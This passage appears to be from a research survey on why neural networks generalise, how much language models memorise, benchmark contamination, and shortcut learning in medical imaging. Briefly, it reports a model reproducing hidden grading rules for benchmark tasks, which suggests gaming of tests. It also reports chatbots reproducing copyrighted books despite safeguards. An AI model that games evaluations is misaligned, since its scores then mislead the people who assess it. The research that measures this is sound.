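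Now suppose the output should always equal the first feature. Example A has features (1, 0, 0) and example B has (1, 0.1, 1), so both outputs should be 1, but someone has recorded B's as 1.2. The table shows what happens when the model uses one, two or all three features to predict the output for a new example, (1, 1, 0).

| Features used | Fitted weights | Fit to A and B | Prediction (correct answer: 1) |
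|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | Approximate | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Exact, only one solution | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 0.02, 0.198 | Exact, smallest-norm solution | 1.02 |

With two features, the model can fit the error of 0.2 only through the second feature, which differs by just 0.1 between A and B. That requires a weight of 2, which makes the prediction for the new example wrong. With three features, the smallest-norm solution fits nearly all the error through the third feature, which the new example lacks. If the new example had a third feature of 1, the prediction would be 1.22, so the mistake is still there, but it only affects examples that share this feature with B.

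Benign overfitting is a perfect fit to noisy data that does little harm to predictions. The name contradicts the usual definition of overfitting, and Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation". They describe work by the statistician Peter Bartlett and others that splits the fitted function into a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise and has little effect elsewhere. Having more parameters than examples isn't enough for this to happen, because the model also needs many directions in which it can fit noise without much effect on its predictions.

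Belkin and colleagues propose that large models generalise because they can represent smoother functions that fit the data, and that training tends to find these functions. When fitted to ten points, a model with 40 random features produced a jagged curve with a norm of about 695, and one with 4,000 produced a smoother curve with a norm of about 159. But a small norm does not reliably indicate good generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly, using a smallest-norm method with no added regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the test error but raised the norm from 220 to 390.

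### Architecture and gradient descent

A learning method's inductive bias is its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One source of this bias is the network's architecture. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with three fully connected hidden layers, which has no built-in assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. It had slightly more parameters than the small Inception network, and without regularisation both networks fitted the correct CIFAR-10 labels perfectly. On the test set, the fully connected network scored 52.39% and Inception scored 85.75%. Parameter count and training accuracy can't explain this 33-point gap.

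The evidence about gradient descent is more mixed. One theory is that the noise from using small random batches steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) found that small batches led to much flatter solutions than large ones, and to a test error 1.61 points lower. But in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) cites experiments in which large networks generalised nearly as well when every step used the whole training set. Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some fit the training data, and even these networks generalised competitively.

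Wilson concludes that the noise can help but isn't necessary. On this view, settings that fit the data and generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than settings that fit and generalise badly. Random guessing is infeasible for networks of practical size, so the experiments can't show directly that this holds for them. But the experiments do make it hard to argue that good generalisation always depends on a special property of gradient descent.

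### A guarantee from compression

A more precise version of the simplicity idea measures a trained network by the size of its compressed file. Let K be that size in bits, n the number of training examples and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Training chooses a network after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to cover every network that training might have chosen. The proof therefore divides the total risk δ among the possible networks, assigning δ·2^(−K) to a network with a K-bit file. These shares add up to at most δ, provided that the file format was fixed in advance and no complete file is the beginning of another.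 Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the network's share and solving for t gives the square root in the formula.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most about 0.26 above its training error. At 1,000,000 bits the bound on this gap is about 2.6, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 360 for the bound to be informative.

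Such compression is possible for some networks. Wilson reports a bound by Sanae Lotfi and others which guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Related guarantees, called PAC-Bayes bounds, can apply to a distribution of networks. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits.

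The compression bound also handles random labels correctly. A random choice among ten classes contains about 3.3 bits of information, so 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images could recover the labels by running a network that had memorised them, so the network's file will almost certainly be at least about that big. The square root is then at least 1.07 and the bound gives no guarantee, as it should for a network that can only guess the labels of new images. Unlike Rademacher complexity, the bound distinguishes a network that has found a compact pattern from one that has memorised noise.

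### Is any of this peculiar to deep learning?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line. If the data are pure noise, the same model uses its higher powers to fit them exactly. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels, and linear models show double descent. All these models combine great flexibility with what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, which penalises complicated solutions without excluding them.

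These examples show that benign overfitting and double descent don't depend on anything unique to neural networks, but they don't explain why neural networks have a bias that suits photographs or language. The polynomial's designer specified its penalty explicitly, whereas a deep network's bias is a side effect of its architecture and training. Wilson says that larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, and calls the reason a fascinating open question.

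Sterkenburg and colleagues see a gap in explanations that appeal to simplicity. Classical theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations say that training picks a simple individual model, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem showing that such a choice should generalise. A model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. For example, a file format that makes one network's file short can make another's long.

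The compression bound applies to an individual network, as the missing theorem would need to. But Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it gives a tight guarantee only if the networks that fit the data are compressible in the chosen format, which is an assumption about the problem. The bound also relies on a class of networks. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) possible files of at most K bits, so a network that compresses to a short file belongs to a small class specified before seeing the data. The proof uses only the network's membership of that class and doesn't require the network to be simple in any further sense.

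This supports Wilson on the mathematics, because a decades-old kind of theorem can certify that a particular large network generalises. But the theorem doesn't explain why a compressible network should fit real photographs at all, which supports Sterkenburg and colleagues on the explanation. The answer might lie in the world, in how people collect and sort data, or in special statistical properties of images. It may also vary with the kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite evidence that the simplicity bias of a common type of network suits image classification well but tables of data poorly.

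### The exception of diffusion models

Image generators are often diffusion models. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) shows that benign overfitting mostly doesn't occur in these models, even though their networks and training methods are much the same as in cases where it does.

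In ordinary regression, the training loss depends only on the function's values at the training examples, so the function can fit them all and still predict well between them. In a diffusion model, the added noise spreads each training image over a region, and the loss depends on the network's output throughout that region. A network that fits perfectly moves every noisy image back towards the training images, because the training set contains no others. To generalise well, it would have to move noisy images towards the much wider range of images that could have been in the set, and it can't do both unless the training images already cover that range closely.

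Farghly and colleagues prove that training error and true error can both be very small only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. If that dimension is 20, halving the lowest noise level used in training multiplies the minimum number of images by about 1,000. The result holds for every architecture, but it assumes the lowest noise level is sufficiently small, so experiments are needed to show what happens in practice.

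In one of these, Farghly and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on part of CIFAR-10 until they stopped improving on the training set. The smallest networks produced poor images, medium-sized ones produced good new images, and the largest reproduced the training images. Test error followed the old U-shaped curve, with no second descent.

Diffusion models can still generalise if something keeps them from fitting their training data too closely. Farghly and colleagues identify two such influences, which are stopping training early and the way a network's output tends to change smoothly from one noise level to the next. Their theorem doesn't apply to language models, which can also reproduce passages from their training text but learn from a different objective.

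## Do large models overfit their training data and benchmarks?

Language models can reproduce passages from their training text, and they get high scores on tests whose questions are widely available online. How much of its training data a model stores is a separate question from whether its scores overstate its ability, since a model could memorize a novel and still have an arithmetic score that accurately reflects its ability.

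### Measuring what a model has stored

Researchers say a model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of known training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words.

Models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce many continuations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. This product is tiny for ordinary text, and even if every token has a probability of 90%, it is only about 0.5%. The paper counts a passage as extracted if the product is at least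 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

They repeated the calculation every 10 characters through 200 books, using 14 models with published weights. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection the books came from. But the extracted passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, and 43% of it even with the threshold raised to 50%. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4%. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and continuing from its own output, Llama produced a near-exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, with no help except a program that inserted the chapter headings.

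Coincidence can't explain this. The researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama's training ended. In one of them, Llama's chance of producing each continuation was below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against copying, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from August and September 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, when simply asked to continue the text. Most of the experiments with other books and models yielded 10% or less.

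Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that models copied far less training data when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the opening words of a training passage. An empty prompt or a single common word often produced as much copying as those opening words, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

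Some reported figures for memorization are much too high. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the paper counted any match of five consecutive words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. "Two cups on the table" would count, and a model could easily produce that without having been trained on the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, and the paper didn't test the method on books the models couldn't have been trained on.

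Cooper is defending a standard that Cooper helped to establish, but a direct measurement supports the objection. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the model OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It correctly continued 7.54% of the older passages for 10 tokens, compared with about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it couldn't have memorised. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

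The same paper shows that a model can store text that nobody could realistically extract. It compares *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1 was trained. For 68.5% of the older book, Llama gave the exact text a higher probability than any of the newer book's original prose. Yet only 12.3% of the older book was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts per passage, and the least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

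### How much can a network hold?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure everything a model stores, whether or not anyone can extract it. They trained small language models on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits of information and each string contains 704.

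A trained model can be used to compress text, because an efficient code gives shorter descriptions to strings to which the model assigns a higher probability. A string with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Suppose a string takes 704 bits to describe without the model. If the model has learned nothing about the string, describing it with the model still takes 704 bits. If it takes only 104, the model must be storing the other 600.

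Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole training set and repeated the experiment with more and more strings. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to memorize the strings.

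*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 does not hold for all models. Both numbers measure how much the models stored with the training procedures used, and models might store more with a better procedure.

Even the lower figure would leave room for many books if it applies to models thousands of times larger. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits at 8 bits per character. At 0.8 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold about 25,000 books of that length, and at 3.6 bits more than 100,000. But it couldn't hold all its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter has about 0.002 bits per token. A model can therefore memorise only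 a few things thoroughly, which fits the uneven results for books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

Memorisation is harder to measure in real text than in random strings because a model can predict much of real text from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore counted only the bits a model saved in compressing the text beyond those saved by a reference model trained on much more text. Small models memorised individual examples until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, where double descent also appeared, they stored less about each example and predicted new text better. On the largest training sets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones.

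Morris and colleagues conclude that reproducing a text doesn't prove memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that it does if the model gives the text a far higher probability than comparable unseen text. The two positions are similar in that both require a baseline for what a good model could predict without memorising the text. Duplicates also explain part of the difference. In the earlier book study, the passages of *Beloved* that all seven of the largest models had memorised were famous quotations repeated across the internet.

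### When does memorisation help?

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner may have to memorise training examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman defines a learning method as memorising an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but probably would not have predicted it without that example in the training set.

The argument depends on rare cases. Collections of photographs or text usually have a "long tail" of kinds of example that each occur only once or twice but together make up a large share of the data. Suppose a network is trained to identify birds on one photograph of each of 1,000 species, and 100 of the photographs are mislabelled. If it memorises all 1,000 labels, it will probably recognise 900 of the species in new photographs. If it ignores labels that only one photograph supports, it can't learn any of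 the species.

A model can't memorise only the correct labels because, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, explains, a mislabelled example looks the same in training as a useful example of something rare. Memorising both is likely to help if most of the labels are right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and language that support Feldman's theory, but warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of them.

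Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, show how memorising errors can harm a network's performance on new problems. They trained small networks to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks memorised the wrong answers and did badly on new sums. But when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the networks got almost all the new sums right. They had learned the rule, but the memorised errors were interfering with it. Early in training, these networks also fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, so networks don't always learn the real pattern first.

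Whether memorisation makes a model less reliable therefore depends on what it has memorised. No general rule gives a person's date of birth, so a model that answers such questions correctly must have memorised the dates. A memorised mistake makes the model's answers to similar questions worse. Memorising a private address or a copyrighted chapter may not reduce accuracy, but may still harm someone if the model reproduces the text. Memorising an exam question makes the exam a less accurate measure of the model's ability.

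### New test sets for old benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Scores can be too high because test questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Scores can also be inflated without a leak, because researchers have spent years trying designs on the same test set and keeping those that scored best.

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each takes a test with 10,000 questions. Luck typically moves a score by about half a percentage point. If luck affects each model independently, the highest scorer will get a little over 71%, and the researcher who picks it will think it is better than the others. Researchers who keep adjusting a model in response to its test score could inflate the score further.

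By 2019, researchers had been using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in this way for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether this had caused overfitting. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then tested models from the past decade, and every one did worse than on the original test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

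| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scoring model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Highest-scoring model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

These drops are too large to be due to chance, which would move a score on the new ImageNet test by only about one point. But the models finished in almost the same order as before, which suggests that overfitting to the old test sets isn't the cause. The top CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

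The better models lost less accuracy on the new test set, which is evidence against reuse of the old test set as the main cause of the drop. If reuse were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had more old scores to learn from. Progress on the old test set also carried over to the new one. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model that had improved from 90% to 95% on the old test would have improved from about 79% to 88% on the new one.

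Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to the old ImageNet level. Some overfitting to the test set is still possible, but it would have to affect old and new models about equally, which seems unlikely. The result also shows that small choices in collecting images can change a score by more than 10 points, and networks face much bigger differences in use.

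### Test questions in the training data

Language models are trained on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are also published, so test questions can end up in the training data. AlexNet's designers could avoid this problem by keeping the training and test images in separate folders. Developers of language models try to filter the test questions out, but a filter that looks for exact copies will miss a paraphrase.

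Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied Recht's idea to GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Other people could hardly tell the two sets apart. They picked out the one new problem among five 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. They also solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was not harder.

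Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new problems, particularly those in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of those problems. But the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic even though its GSM8k score was inflated.

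The models' training data were secret, so the GSM1k researchers couldn't tell how many copies of the test each model's data contained. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) controlled that number by training models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to scores, but around 100 raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. These models were too small to do competition mathematics, so they could only reproduce memorised solutions. Larger models might combine memorisation with real skill.

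More training on fresh text diluted the advantage models gained from leaked benchmark questions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) also found that this advantage faded as pretraining went on, but part of it came back when developers trained the model further to answer questions. The advantage may therefore be larger in the finished chatbot than it appears after pretraining.

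*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaked benchmark questions in four recent Chinese models that had only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the official answers, and one reproduced a typo, "examble". Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of those in GSM8k. The researchers then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

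| Model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The second column isn't an estimate of true ability, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.66 under this rule, but it can surely write more than 4% of such short programs. The rule also misses paraphrased leaks. Still, the table shows that contamination varies greatly between models, and that word-for-word leaks contributed very little to the scores of two of the four.

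The same study tested finished models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder. Another result is more difficult to explain without overfitting. One task from a different benchmark asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and gave no limits on how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact range for all four voices that the hidden grading program would check. In this kind of test, its lists included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3.

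These models still score above 60% on the altered tasks, so they can do a lot of programming. But the last 10 or 15 points of a score on a familiar benchmark are suspect.

### Picking the best result

A score can mislead even when the test questions are new. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's result.

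This is the same effect as in the 100-model example, with votes in place of test questions. In the paper's simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes in a direct comparison. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical or nearly identical versions.

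*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how developers now present their models mainly in press releases and blog posts, which highlight results on benchmarks that the developers select themselves. Even when every number in such a post is correct, the choice of benchmarks can give too favourable an impression of the model.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

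In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tries to explain why benchmarks have been so useful despite the standard criticisms, including that they encourage gaming and that good results on them often don't carry over to the real world. Hardt argues that people should use benchmarks to rank models. Scores change from one dataset to another even when the datasets are similar, but rankings are surprisingly stable.

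Recht's results fit this very well. So do the results from ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt's own group has found that benchmark rankings hold up less well for language models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, for example, removing credit for leaked questions moved ERNIE from first place to last. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that inflated scores need not change a ranking, which is true if they are all inflated about equally. But rankings also differ across benchmarks. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compares 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, where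 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders.

A likely reason that language model rankings differ between benchmarks is that each model has its own training data, which may include a lot of practice for one benchmark and none for another. In the ImageNet contest, by contrast, everyone had the same training images. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, and find that the rankings then agree better.

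This supports a narrower version of Hardt's claim, that rankings are reliable when the models have had similar preparation. The remedy compares what models could do after more training, but most people use a model without training it further. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best available model makes few enough mistakes for a hospital to use it. The ImageNet model that led on the old test was still among the top three on the new one, but its error rate rose from 17% to 28%.

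## Why do networks that pass their tests fail in use?

When researchers split one collection of examples into a training set and a test set, any accidental pattern in the collection ends up in both. Pomerleau's network would have done just as well on held-out images of the same road because they also showed grass, so researchers could not have told from the score that the network was following the grass.

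Two linear models can agree on every example from one source and disagree on other inputs. Suppose that in every example from the source, the first feature is twice the second and the correct output is 2.5 times the first. A model with weights 2.5 and 0 uses only the first feature, and a model with weights 0 and 5 uses only the second. Both predict 5 for the input (2, 1) and 10 for (4, 2), and more examples from this source can't distinguish them. But for (2, 0), which the source never produces, the first model predicts 5 and the second predicts 0.

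### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether this happens with medical images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling was also more liberal, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

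The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Even the first figure is misleading, because the network could raise its score on the combined X-rays by telling the two hospitals apart. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays at all, scored 0.861 on the combined set.

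For example, suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each and disease rates of 34% and 1%. A model that uses only the hospital's name flags everyone at the first as sick and clears everyone at the second. It catches 340 of the 350 sick patients, or 97%, and correctly clears 990 of the 1,650 healthy ones, or 60%. Its AUC is the average of those two rates, 0.79. Yet it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital, because it gives every patient there the same answer.

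Zech's pneumonia network wasn't given the name of the hospital each X-ray came from, but the images contain that information. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right were a strong clue, but they weren't necessary, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

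*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a network may have access to such information without relying on it for a diagnosis. In a related experiment, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
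|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the networks did better at the hospitals they were trained on and worse in Indiana. This gap almost disappeared when the hospital didn't predict the disease, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. Networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large one than at their own (0.695 instead of 0.750, and 0.717 instead of 0.802), but not significantly worse in Indiana. The individual Indiana figures are rough, because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

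The networks generalised well to new patients as long as those patients came from the same mixture of hospitals, so none of this is overfitting in the usual sense.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of a single problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives the right answers on the standard test but fails under other conditions, because it isn't what the designers wanted the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in animal psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems.

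The usual animal example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to programs. Their best-known case is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. This classifier was an older type, not a deep network, so the problem isn't limited to deep learning.

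Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

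Mixing images from around the world does not fully explain the loss. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, those networks also did well on images from their own collection and badly on the other. Performance also fell on the other collection for simpler models and for networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

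Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the markers for the left and right sides of the body, which differed in style between the sources. The researchers then edited the images to test which cues mattered. Putting a marker typical of positive images on a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

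Testing a network at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and can still do so at other hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could beat chance at the new one without detecting any sign of disease. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example, the chest tube that patients often have while being treated for a collapsed lung. The tube is much easier to see than the collapse, so a network that detects tubes could score well in one hospital after another and still miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

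### When chance decides

In the pneumonia study, using the hospital as a cue raised the test score. In other cases, several cues would give equally good scores, and which one the network uses may depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The two linear models above are a small example.

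They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, all starting from a version already trained on 300 million images. They then tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artificially degraded versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

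| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. Their scores on pixelated photographs varied more than 20 times as much, and a network's score on ordinary photographs did not help predict its score on pixelated ones. A developer who picked the network that did best on the usual test would therefore have got a more or less random level of performance on pixelated images.

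Much more training data helped BiT, whose accuracy on pixelated images was nearly three times as high. But its copies still differed from one another far more on degraded images than on ordinary ones, even though they had all started from the same pretrained network.

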